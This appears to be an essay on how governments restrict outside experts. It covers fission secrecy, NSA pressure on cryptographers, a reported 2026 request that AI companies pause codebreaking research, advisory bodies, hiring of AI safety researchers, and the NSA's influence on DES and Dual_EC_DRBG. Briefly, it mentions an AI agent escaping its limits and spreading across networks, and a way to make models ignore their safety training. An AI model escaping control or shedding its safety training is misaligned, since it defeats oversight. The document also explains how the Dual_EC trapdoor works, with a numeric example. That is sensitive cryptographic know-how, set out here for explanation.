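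The silence may have slowed the German project. Szilard and Fermi learned in 1940 that very pure graphite would work in a reactor, but they did not publish the result. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested graphite in 1941 and found that it absorbed too many neutrons, apparently because his samples contained impurities. German researchers relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce and came mainly from a plant in Norway that the Allies attacked. Historians disagree about how much Bothe's mistake mattered, since the German army had other reasons for choosing heavy water.

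The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed the same silence. In early 1942, while serving in the air force, he visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreigners had responded to his 1940 discovery that uranium can split spontaneously. He found no responses, and saw that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. Soviet spies had already reported on British bomb research, so the letter was probably not decisive. Still, although the committee had kept the results secret, an attentive reader could tell from the missing papers which subject the Americans thought important.

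### The NSA and the codebreakers

The NSA at first faced a harder problem than Breit had, because the United States was not fighting a world war and the people the agency wanted to restrain were building a new academic field and did not agree that their work was dangerous.

In the 1960s the journalist David Kahn wrote *The Codebreakers*, a history of cryptography with a chapter on the NSA. According to James Bamford's *The Puzzle Palace* (1982), NSA officials considered buying the copyright and breaking into Kahn's home. His publisher, Macmillan, sent the manuscript to the Defense Department, which replied that publication would not be in the national interest. The NSA's director then visited Macmillan's chairman and asked for a few deletions. Kahn agreed to cut some passages about the agency's work with its British counterpart, and the book came out in 1967. The NSA had few ways to force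 him to cut more, since he had no clearance and had worked largely from open sources and interviews.

A decade later, academics were designing codes the NSA might be unable to break. Inman, who became director in 1977, tried persuasion after the outcry over the secrecy order on George Davida's encryption device. He gave an interview to *Science* in 1978, which was unheard of for an NSA director, and made a public speech in January 1979. He argued that open research could help foreign governments protect their messages from the NSA and find weaknesses in American codes, but he couldn't give examples without revealing which codes the NSA could read.

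The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 at the NSA's request. Its members included Davida, Martin Hellman and the NSA's general counsel. The NSA first raised the possibility of a law requiring review. The group would not support that, and in February 1981 it recommended a voluntary trial. Authors could send papers on cryptography to the NSA, which would reply promptly and explain any objection as far as secrecy allowed. If an author disagreed, a committee of five people with security clearances would advise both sides, but the author would make the final decision. The NSA's director would appoint two of the committee's members, and the president's science adviser would choose the other three from names suggested by the National Academy of Sciences.

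Davida was the only member to dissent. He argued that businesses and private citizens needed strong encryption, which only open research was likely to produce. He also argued that review would drive good people out of the field, while foreign researchers would carry on. He thought the NSA had not shown that any published paper had done harm. Supporters could reply that such proof would have been secret, but the agency could use that argument to justify a request about any paper.

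Some researchers sent papers to the NSA, which asked for changes to only a few. Many others ignored the scheme, and nothing happened to them. By the late 1980s, academics in several countries were publishing work on cryptography, so the NSA could no longer keep an idea secret by persuading a few Americans not to publish it.

In 1989 Ralph Merkle, a cryptographer at Xerox, wrote a paper describing two fast ciphers, Khufu and Khafre. Xerox sent it to the NSA, which asked the company not to publish. Xerox, which did a lot of business with the government, agreed. But outside reviewers already had the paper, and one gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy campaigner, who posted it on the internet. Merkle presented the ciphers at a conference the following year. Within a few years other cryptographers had found attacks on weaker versions of both, which they could not have done if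 Xerox had kept the paper to itself.

Xerox's agreement to hold back research matters more for AI than Gilmore's leak does. Xerox had contracts to protect, whereas Inman could offer academics little more than the sense of having done their duty. The decision was also the company's, so Merkle would have had to defy his employer to publish.

### The request to AI companies in 2026

Until the summer of 2026, AI companies were publishing their results on codebreaking. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, described two attacks that researchers had found with the company's Claude Mythos Preview model. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method meant to resist quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected systems in use. The cryptographer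 Matthew Green, quoted the next day by Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at this work, because the world was moving to new encryption methods that needed testing.

In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported for Axios, citing no named sources, that the Trump administration and the leading AI companies had discussed encryption privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre that they were advancing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work.

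Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, reprinted by Geo News, 2026). Both said Google's work had nearly stopped in November, and one said Anthropic's had been on hold since October, but VandeHei thought it was unclear whether every company had complied. On 30 November, Anthropic published new research on lattice cryptography, a basis for many quantum-resistant methods. Any pause therefore did not stop all publication, though the company may have finished that research earlier.

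On 2 December, the NSA and two other federal cybersecurity bodies gave the first official confirmation of the discoveries. They said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed them, and that they affected some encryption now in use but did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The same day, the NSA urged operators of military and classified networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. It did not identify the weakened systems (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, supported the faster move.

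In comments collected in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to act as if anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main older kinds of public-key encryption, was at risk. He wrote that officials or companies had briefed Cloudflare but that it couldn't yet give all the details, so readers had to take his warning on trust.

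The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). Under the request, any further work would go to a small team at each company that coordinated closely with the agency. The New York Times reported the request some weeks later, on 3 December, citing people familiar with the matter.

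Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for her work on the theory of cryptography, responded the next day to the wider question of how to handle such discoveries. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) welcomed coordination with security agencies over when to disclose a dangerous result, but opposed slowing the research itself. She argued that cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried and failed to break it. She also did not think anyone could confine a mathematical discovery to one country or a few companies. The article disclosed that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on that.

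On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet, and had promptly told the government. The companies had consulted officials closely on "what to disclose and when". They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They did not mention a pause, but they cited Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries, which suggests that they disagreed with at least part of what the government wanted.

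The White House promoted the companies' statement alongside one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who called cooperation with the companies essential. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the two sides had coordinated their messages to calm fears about encryption.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more accommodating in a podcast released on 6 December. He described encryption as a special case and said the government had "correctly" decided that it should control who sees such work and when. Altman did not confirm a pause either, but he is the most senior company figure to publicly accept the government's control over this research.

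The following day Reuters reported that the NSA was considering stricter rules. Its two anonymous sources said the agency might require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, ask to see important findings first, and limit how far commercial users could search for weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Officials would need some legal basis to enforce them on private research.

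The NSA replied on 8 December, telling Lotz (2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*) that it "is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". It said it was working with the companies to protect their models, research and staff from foreign spies. But DiMolfetta (2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*) noted that the agency did not say whether it had asked them to pause or narrow their cryptography research.

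The NSA probably made a request of this kind. Three news organisations reported it, although some of them may have relied on the same sources, and neither the agency nor the companies have specifically denied it. The request's wording and duration are unknown, as is what the companies expected to happen if they refused.

### What outsiders cannot see

The academics whom Inman approached wanted to publish, so staying silent would have been a concession. An AI company, however, might want to withhold a codebreaking method to stay ahead of competitors, to avoid blame if criminals used it, or to please an agency that also influences its contracts. Anthropic and OpenAI may have withheld their methods for any of these reasons as well as to protect the public. But they also gain prestige from impressive results, as Anthropic did in July, so they lose something by staying silent.

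It is hard for outsiders to learn much from what AI companies don't publish, because the companies have mixed motives for withholding research. Flerov noticed a gap because American physicists had been publishing many papers on fission and then stopped. AI companies have always published selectively. If one released nothing on cryptography for six months, an outsider could not tell whether its models had produced no results, its lawyers were worried, or the NSA had asked it not to publish.

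In 1974, IBM researchers designing the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard found a powerful way to attack ciphers. The method, now called differential cryptanalysis, compares how small changes in a message alter its encrypted form. They strengthened the design against it and, after talking to the NSA, kept the method secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered and published it around 1990, and Don Coppersmith of IBM described the company's earlier work in 1994.

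In the meantime, academics could not use the method to test other ciphers. IBM had also refused to explain some of its design choices, and critics reasonably suspected that the NSA had weakened the cipher. The agency had pressed for a shorter key, which did weaken it, but the unexplained design choices made it stronger. IBM's silence protected a secret that the NSA valued, but it also meant that outsiders could not judge whether their suspicions were justified.

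The 2026 request could also restrict people who never received it. Anthropic and OpenAI said they were adding safeguards to stop their commercial models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. An independent researcher using one of these models to test an encryption system might find that it refuses to help. She would have had no say in the restriction, and might not know whether the company or the government had wanted it. A voluntary agreement with a few companies could therefore affect far more researchers than Breit's committee did, because so many now depend on those companies' tools.

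A clearance requirement would make this worse. According to one of Reuters' sources, officials might classify work by some non-American cryptographers, who would then be unable to read it.

The companies' models are also the subject of much AI safety research. If a company agreed not to discuss a model's ability to break codes, an independent evaluator of that model who did not know that evidence was missing could not correct for it. She might judge the model safer than it was, or spend months looking for an ability that the company had already measured.

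### Time for repairs

The best argument for holding back research is that it gives people time to fix the problems it reveals. In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the system that translates internet names into numerical addresses. An attacker could have used it to send people to fake versions of real websites. Kaminsky told a small group of experts, who met at Microsoft in March and prepared a fix in secret. On 8 July many companies released their fixes together. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate about the flaw for another month, but the details came out after 13 days.

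Those 13 days were useful, but the preceding months of silence were much more useful. Only a small group knew of the flaw, its members agreed it was serious, and everyone knew roughly when the secrecy would end. Kaminsky also told the public that the flaw existed, so system owners knew they had to act.

Replacing the internet's encryption will take much longer. Anthropic and OpenAI said they expected to move their own systems to quantum-resistant methods in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had planned. Hospitals, banks and power companies with old equipment may need considerably longer, and a request to keep quiet until everyone has finished could last indefinitely. Waiting also cannot protect messages that foreign governments have already copied, hoping to decrypt them later, although it may delay when they can read them.

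Keeping an attack unpublished gives defenders time as long as nobody else finds it. Stopping the research also leaves spies nothing new to steal, which matters if the companies cannot keep them out. But then defenders don't learn which other systems are weak. When Anthropic found the weakness in HAWK, users still had time to choose another method. If its researchers had stopped earlier, someone might have found the weakness only after people relied on HAWK.

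The sensible length of such a pause therefore depends largely on how close rivals are. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind. If those estimates are right, Chinese researchers might soon have tools as strong as those American companies had when they stopped. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail for this reason. He may be too confident, because a rival also needs to look in the right place and use enough computing power. But every rival could learn from the public warning of 2 December that there was something to find, much as Flerov had learned from the empty journals.

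An independent safety group could face a similar request if it found a way to make every leading model ignore its safety training. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The group could give AI companies the same deadline and lose little, because it would still choose the publication date and could tell the public in the meantime that the problem existed. If an agency asked it to stop looking for such flaws, with no end date, the group would lose the freedom to choose what it studies, and the companies would have to find and fix the flaws without outside researchers.

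## Advisory roles, secondments and hiring

An agency can also bring in an outside expert. She may advise it part-time while keeping her job, join it on loan from her employer, or resign and become an official. Each role brings her closer to decisions than publishing a paper would, but she gives up some freedom.

A part-time adviser usually answers questions chosen by officials, and the agency owns her answers. She can decline a question, and her own employer still pays her salary. After she stops advising, she can write about the subject, but she can't disclose secrets and by custom doesn't disclose what she told officials.

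A secondee works full-time for a government agency while her usual employer keeps her job open. The US Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets universities and some nonprofits lend staff to federal agencies for up to two years, usually with the option of two more. A government manager sets her tasks and the agency owns her work. She can publish again when she returns to her old job, but her employer may hope to lend the agency more people and so may not want her to annoy it.

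A researcher who becomes an official gives up more freedom to speak while she has the job. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their duties. After she leaves, she can criticise the agency as long as she doesn't disclose confidential information. American law permanently bars her from representing a new employer to the government on specific matters she handled, such as a contract, but it doesn't stop her from publishing. Senior British officials need approval for new outside jobs for up to two years after leaving government.

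### The adviser's bargain

Officials share their plans with an adviser and listen to her objections, and in return they expect her not to attack the final decision in public. In *The Advisor's Dilemma*, a chapter of their 1974 book *Advice and Dissent*, the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel explain that an adviser who speaks out expects to lose her access and fears that a "yes man" will replace her. She has often spent years working her way up to an important committee, and her colleagues respect her partly because she sits on it.

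Confidentiality is useful because officials will not discuss half-formed plans with someone who might repeat them to a newspaper. Advisers also defended it by comparing themselves to lawyers, who keep their clients' secrets, or by saying that the president answers to the voters. Primack and von Hippel replied that, under the lawyer comparison, Congress and the public are the opposing side and have few lawyers. They thought an adviser should speak out if a policy might threaten public health or welfare, or if officials were misrepresenting the facts. Their case is strongest when there is misrepresentation. An adviser who has only lost an argument has less reason to complain, because elected officials may have weighed drawbacks she was not asked to consider.

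Primack and von Hippel also thought that advisers overestimate how much they will achieve by staying. Suppose an adviser has a 10% chance of changing a decision by going public. If she stays quiet, she expects to advise on five more equally important decisions, with a 5% chance of changing each. That gives her about a 23% chance of changing at least one, so she stays quiet. But Primack and von Hippel observed that people in politics often have to cut their hopes to a tenth once they see how hard it is to get anything done. If her chance is 0.5% per decision, her chance of changing at least one is only about 2.5%, and going public would have been the better choice.

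### The hydrogen bomb

The General Advisory Committee, a nine-member panel led by J. Robert Oppenheimer that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, kept to the bargain in 1949. Eight members met that October to consider the hydrogen bomb. They recommended more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield, but the General Advisory Committee (1949) told the commission that no member would endorse a high-priority effort to build the new bomb, even though they thought a determined effort would probably succeed within five years. Six wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally, because it might become "a weapon of genocide". Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the decision to depend on the Soviet response to a proposal that both countries renounce it.

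The committee asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement. After a senator accidentally mentioned the bomb on television, *The Washington Post* reported on it on 18 November. Instead of granting the committee's request, President Truman then barred officials and scientific advisers from discussing the bomb in public. The advisers seem to have obeyed, according to *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989). Scientists who did not advise the government could still speak, and two prominent ones, Harold Urey and Arthur Compton, publicly supported the bomb.

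Truman approved the project on 31 January 1950 in a seven-minute meeting. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, took the news to the committee and wrote in his diary that it was "like a funeral party", especially when he told them "we were all gagged". Some members asked whether they should resign, and Lilienthal urged them to stay. In March the commission forbade its consultants to discuss even unclassified technical aspects of the bomb. When Hans Bethe, a physicist who consulted for the commission, wrote about the bomb for *Scientific American* that spring, officials demanded cuts and destroyed 3,000 printed copies.

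Several of the bomb's opponents believed that secrecy had defeated them. Galison and Bernstein are more doubtful, and consider Truman's decision virtually inevitable. A poll taken around the time of his announcement found 73% in favour and 18% against. But about half of the respondents wanted to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union first, which was close to what Fermi and Rabi had proposed. The public had never heard their case, though some opponents, including Bethe and Leo Szilard, had themselves preferred to avoid a public debate that autumn.

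The committee's report remained secret for about 25 years. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, then argued in his Scientific American article *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that its advice had been basically correct. By then the advice could no longer affect the decision. Keeping quiet also did not protect Oppenheimer, whose opposition to the bomb became one of the charges in his security case.

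### Richard Garwin and the supersonic transport

Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist, belonged to the President's Science Advisory Committee. In early 1969 he led a panel for President Nixon's science adviser on the supersonic transport, an airliner that Boeing was designing with federal money. The panel recommended that the government stop paying for it. Nixon went ahead with the project that September, and the White House kept the panel's report secret.

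The science adviser was Lee DuBridge, who had also signed the 1949 advice against the hydrogen bomb. In March 1969 he wrote privately that the government should not subsidise an aircraft that had neither commercial appeal nor public acceptance. A year later he told a senator that he now shared the president's faith in the project. He gave a congressman a simpler explanation: "I am a soldier." Primack and von Hippel record both answers in *The Supersonic Transport*, another chapter of their book.

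Garwin accepted invitations to testify before Congress after DuBridge mentioned the panel's report in public. The report stayed secret, but Garwin gave his own opinion of the aircraft. He described how officials had relaxed the contract each time Boeing failed to meet it, and said the plane would make as much noise at an airport as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. In 1970 the House of Representatives approved the money by only four votes. The Senate rejected it that December, and Congress ended the project the following spring.

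Garwin shares the credit with William Shurcliff, a physicist who ran a citizens' campaign from his home in his spare time, using only public information. Primack and von Hippel thought Shurcliff was perhaps the most effective scientist opposing the aircraft. They also thought Congress dropped it mainly because other spending seemed more urgent. But Garwin's service inside government made people listen to him, and he could tell them that officials had already heard these objections.

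According to The Harvard Crimson's *Presidential Advisors*, an interview from January 1972, people in government thought it "bad taste" for even a part-time adviser to join a public debate. Garwin's income didn't depend on their approval, because his contract with IBM let him spend a third of his time advising the government while the company paid his salary. Garwin (2022), in *My Seven Decades of Science “Advising”*, called that contract essential to his work with the government.

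In January 1973 Nixon announced that he was disbanding the committee. Its members had learned of his decision the previous autumn, at a meeting about how to improve their relations with him. Garwin thinks his report on the airliner may have contributed. Guyford Stever, who took over some of the science adviser's duties, agrees in *Tumult* (Stever, 2002) that the immediate reason was public criticism by current and former members, most of all over Nixon's plan for missile defence, but he considered that explanation too simple. The National Security Council's staff had grown since 1961 and taken over the military questions on which the scientists had built their reputation, and President Johnson had already begun to lose confidence in the scientists over Vietnam.

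Garwin's testimony may therefore have both helped to stop a bad project and deprived later presidents of an independent committee. An adviser who is deciding whether to speak has to consider her colleagues' access as well as her own. Advisers can also lose their access without testifying against the president. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including a board that was investigating Chinese hacking of American telephone companies.

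The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 generally requires federal advisory committees to meet in public and open their records, with exceptions for classified matters. Primack and von Hippel expected the act to make advice harder to misuse, but warned in *Toward an Open Advisory System* that the problem had "a certain timeless quality".

### JASON

JASON is a group of about 50 academics who have advised American defence and intelligence agencies since around 1960. Agencies bring them problems, the members work on these together for several weeks a year, and the nonprofit MITRE Corporation manages the contract. JASON's members elect their own successors. The Defense Department chooses its other scientific advisers, often from the defence industry, according to Nature's *JASON past present and future* (2017). Between half and three-quarters of JASON's studies are classified.

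In the summer of 1966 a JASON group wrote a secret report concluding that the bombing of North Vietnam was not working. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara used it to argue against more bombing, but President Johnson was not persuaded. The scientists had also proposed an electronic barrier to block supplies to the Vietcong as a better alternative to bombing. The military built part of the barrier and went on bombing. One leader of the study told Primack and von Hippel, "I was a dupe", and resigned from all his government advisory posts.

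In 2002 all of JASON's members were tenured professors, so an agency could end their consulting work but not their careers. That year DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that had funded JASON for decades, insisted that it admit two Silicon Valley executives and an engineer. The members decided that the three were not good enough, and DARPA cancelled the contract, as Physics Today's *JASON Courts New Sponsor After DARPA Cancels Contract* reported. An agency spokesperson said the group had too many physicists. That was a fair complaint, since JASON now advised on biological weapons and electronics, but an agency that picks members can also pick people who will agree with it. Another Pentagon office gave JASON a $3.3 million contract within months.

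In April 2019 a congressman revealed that the Pentagon was ending its support for JASON. A spokesperson said the department had not terminated the contract but had decided not to renew it, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon Is Killing a Key Independent-Research Program* (2019). The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) kept JASON going with $5 million for eight months and three studies, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Awards MITRE Corp. $5M Contract for JASON Studies* (2019). Members of both parties protested, and in December Congress ordered the Pentagon to restore the old arrangement.

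The rescue gave JASON reason to be grateful to the NNSA, whose plans it reviews. The agency wants to build new plutonium cores for nuclear weapons, partly because the old ones are ageing. In 2006 JASON found that most types of core would last at least a century. In 2019, the year of the rescue, it wrote a two-page assessment urging the government to restart production "expeditiously", and the NNSA used the assessment to justify its plans. There is no evidence that gratitude affected the advice, though the sequence of events looks bad.

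JASON's next study, *Plutonium Aging* (2026), suggests that the group's members can still reach inconvenient findings. It concluded that the plutonium was ageing slowly and that the effects so far did not call present weapons into question, although it also recommended building up the capacity to make new cores. But the NNSA controlled who could read it. The summary was unclassified, but its cover restricted it to the NNSA and its contractors. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns against the new cores, says the agency tried to withhold even the summary from the public. *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (Liang, 2026) reports that the NNSA released the summary in August 2026 but withheld the full report, which Congress had commissioned.

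JASON's members are therefore free to reach their own findings, turn down questions and leave, but they cannot publish freely. The arrangement works best when someone with power wants the answer. POGO's *JASON and the Bureaucrats* recounts how an official, Peter Zimmerman, spent $20,000 on a JASON review of a proposed "hafnium bomb", a grenade-sized weapon with the power of a small atomic bomb. The scientists found fatal flaws, and Congress soon cancelled the programme. Zimmerman thought this saved tens of millions of dollars. JASON's advice in 1966 was also sound, but the president did not want it.

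### Who moves where in AI safety

Paul Christiano has worked in industry, the nonprofit sector and government. He led research at OpenAI on making language models follow human intentions, then left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR. In 2023 he joined the advisory board of the British taskforce that became UK AISI, alongside the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. He was also a trustee of the body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, a role he gave up in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. Some staff at the institute's parent agency reportedly objected to his links with effective altruism.

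METR, the outside organisation Christiano had started, grew under other leaders after his move. But someone who joins an agency can't control what it becomes. The institute he joined is now CAISI, which no longer publishes its research and has reportedly been asked to answer informally to a White House office. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early 2025 and went to Anthropic.

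UK AISI recruited much of its early leadership from people who already worked on AI safety. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at OpenAI. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. Yarin Gal and Christopher Summerfield took senior research posts but remained professors at Oxford, so they had jobs to return to. Hiring Irving and Leung did not reduce the number of independent critics, because both came from companies. Hiring from universities or nonprofits may reduce it, and UK AISI already has about four times as many technical staff as the nonprofit METR.

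Former security officials have joined AI companies as directors and advisers. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who ran the NSA until February 2024, joined OpenAI's board that June and sat on its safety and security committee. In August 2025 Anthropic set up a national security advisory council whose members included David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, who had headed the NNSA when it rescued JASON. These people know how agencies work and which threats the agencies take seriously, but they may also find an agency's requests more persuasive than other directors or advisers would. When the NSA asked AI companies to pause their cryptography research, OpenAI could have asked Nakasone for advice, although there is no public evidence that he played any part in its response.

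Because of this movement, an independent evaluator may use a grant from one former colleague to test a model built by another. Critics have attacked METR over such ties. Shared history also helps people exchange technical information quickly, and it is hard to avoid in a field with so few experts.

### Calling in experts during a crisis

The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, wants the US government to be able to borrow experts within days. Its 2025 plan, *Building AI Surge Capacity*, covers emergencies such as the theft of a powerful model or an AI agent that escapes its limits and spreads across networks. Most of the experts who could help are outside government, at AI companies, universities and nonprofits such as Redwood Research. Even the government's faster ways of hiring them routinely take three to six months.

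Each existing way for agencies to bring in outside experts has a drawback. The loan scheme for universities and nonprofits excludes companies. Agencies can hire consultants from companies, but not to do work that regular employees already do. A more flexible type of appointment doesn't let the agency share the cost with the expert's employer. Company staff also tend to own shares or options, which create conflicts of interest, and few would sell them for a few weeks of public service.

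These obstacles are worst for company staff, so in an emergency an agency might find it easier to borrow staff from nonprofits and universities. That would help avoid conflicts of interest, but it would take people from the organisations the public relies on for independent criticism. If an agency borrowed 5 of METR's 25 technical staff for two months during a crisis, METR would lose a fifth of its technical capacity when journalists and legislators most wanted an outside opinion.

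The institute's most ambitious proposal is a national reserve corps. Members would get security clearances in advance, train together, and leave their regular jobs for short periods of government service, with pay and job protection like those of military reservists. The US Army tried something similar in June 2025, when it made four technology executives, including one from OpenAI, part-time officers in its reserve. The institute also recommends faster clearances, and retainer contracts that commit experts to start work as soon as the government calls.

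A reserve corps would probably improve the response to a real emergency. Without one, officials responding to the theft of a model would depend heavily on the company that lost it. But reservists would be bound by their clearances even when they weren't on duty. A reservist who wanted to criticise how the government handled one crisis would have to consider whether it would still call her for the next.

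### Lost critics or better decisions

Some people think government hiring drains a small pool of critics, while others think it puts knowledge of AI risks where officials can use it. Both could be right, depending on who is hired. A company engineer who joins UK AISI becomes freer to criticise her old employer's models, while an independent researcher who takes the same job can no longer publicly criticise the institute's tests.

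Finding out which effect is larger would require following individuals over many years, and nobody appears to have published such a study of AI safety researchers. A good study would record what they published about governments and companies before, during and after their official jobs, and compare them with similar researchers who turned down an offer or narrowly missed one. It would also check whether their old organisations replaced them. Measuring their influence would be harder, because it would require records of what officials planned to do before hearing the advice.

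Studies of other officials disagree on whether the prospect of a later job makes them more lenient. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) studied lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined firms that defend companies against it. On the whole, these lawyers had been tougher in their enforcement work than their colleagues, perhaps because winning against a firm's clients showed the firm their skill. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, perhaps because rejecting a firm's applications would only have annoyed it.

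Both studies concern officials who moved to private employers, so they are only a rough guide to how researchers who hope to join the government might behave. An agency that hired people for finding flaws in its tests would encourage outside criticism. If it hired only people who had never embarrassed it, researchers would notice, and some might soften their papers years before they applied.

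## Government control of technical standards and safety tests

An agency can limit what outside experts know without hiring them, funding them or giving them clearances. If it writes the official test of a technology, keeps the results and decides who may examine new products early, outsiders can still publish what they like, but they must rely on the evidence the agency releases. Some will conclude that they can learn more only by building closer ties with the agency.

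Technical standards give an agency a similar power. A standard is a published specification that manufacturers follow so that their products work together, and governments often buy only products that meet it. The NSA influenced two important encryption standards. It helped protect one against an attack that academics had not yet discovered, and it almost certainly built a backdoor into the other. Outside experts suspected sabotage in both cases, but for years they couldn't prove it or rule it out.

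### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the US National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, asked for an encryption method to protect unclassified government and business data. IBM submitted the most promising design. The bureau had little expertise in cryptography, so it asked the NSA to evaluate the design, and in 1977 it adopted the result as the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

DES encrypts data in 64-bit blocks using a secret 56-bit key. It splits each block in half and puts it through 16 rounds. In each round, it combines one half with part of the key, passes the result through eight lookup tables called S-boxes, and uses their output to change the other half. Each S-box replaces six bits with four. An attacker could undo the other steps with simple algebra, so the cipher's security depended heavily on the numbers in the S-boxes. The numbers were public, but neither IBM nor the NSA would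 explain the reasons for them.

IBM had chosen the S-boxes in DES to resist differential cryptanalysis, an attack it had discovered in 1974 and kept secret. If a particular difference between two inputs to an S-box often produces the same difference between the outputs, an attacker can trace that pattern through many rounds of encryption and recover part of the key. IBM picked S-boxes in which no such pattern was very common. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the attack and tried it on the full cipher in the early 1990s, but it needed about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) chosen messages, too many to be practical. They also found that randomly chosen S-boxes would have been much weaker.

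The short key was a weakness because each bit removed from a key halves the number of keys an attacker has to try. According to a declassified internal NSA history, the agency tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. That left about 72 quadrillion possible keys, 256 times fewer than 64 bits would have allowed. In 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, could try every key in about 20 hours. Few organisations other than a large intelligence agency would have paid for one. By 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in under three days.

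The Senate intelligence committee investigated the NSA's role in the Data Encryption Standard in 1978. It reported that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough and had indirectly helped with the S-boxes, the cipher's substitution tables, but had not tampered with the design. The committee published only a summary, so critics could not check the evidence behind it.

The NSA's involvement left DES users well protected against sophisticated cryptanalysis but poorly protected against anyone who could afford enough computing power to try every key. That suited an agency that wanted to secure American data and also read foreign messages. An official could reasonably have defended this compromise, but nobody explained it to the businesses that relied on DES.

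### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, so computers need random numbers to make them. Most computers use a generator, a program that produces a long series of numbers from a small amount of true randomness. The generator keeps a hidden number called its state, which it uses at each step to calculate an output and a new state. Anyone who learns the state can calculate all the later outputs and any keys made from them.

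NIST published a standard in 2006 that contained four random number generators, including one from the NSA called Dual_EC_DRBG. It was much slower than the others, and its output was slightly biased, so cryptographers wondered why anyone would want it. It used two constants, P and Q, both points on an elliptic curve. The standard gave their values but no evidence of how the NSA had produced them.

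A small example with ordinary numbers shows the danger. Q is 2, P is 27, and each result is the remainder after dividing by 101. If the state is *s*, the output is Qˢ and the next state is Pˢ. Starting from a state of 10, 2¹⁰ is 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 14, so the output is 14. The next state is the remainder of 27¹⁰, which is 6. An eavesdropper may see the 14 but should have no way to find the 6.

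But suppose whoever chose the constants made P by raising Q to the seventh power. In this example, 2⁷ is 128, which leaves a remainder of 27. That person can also raise the output to the seventh power, and 14⁷ leaves a remainder of 6, which is the hidden state. This always works because (Qˢ)⁷ equals (Q⁷)ˢ, which is Pˢ.

In the small example, anyone could find the 7 by trying a few numbers. With a real elliptic curve, nobody knows a practical way to find the secret number from P and Q, but someone who picked the number first and used it to calculate one point from the other would know it. The generator also dropped 16 bits of each output, which barely helped because an attacker could try all 65,536 possibilities on an ordinary computer.

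In 2004, John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked where Q came from. A contractor working on the standard replied that Q was in essence a public key for some random private key. He added that the NSA had rejected generating Q another way and did not want him to discuss this publicly. Kelsey disclosed the exchange ten years later.

In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained the trapdoor in a short conference talk. They showed that someone with the secret number would need only about 32 bytes of output to predict the rest. They did not accuse anyone of having the number, because they couldn't know whether anyone did. NIST left the generator in the standard. The standard allowed users to make their own constants, but in practice companies that wanted government certification used the official ones.

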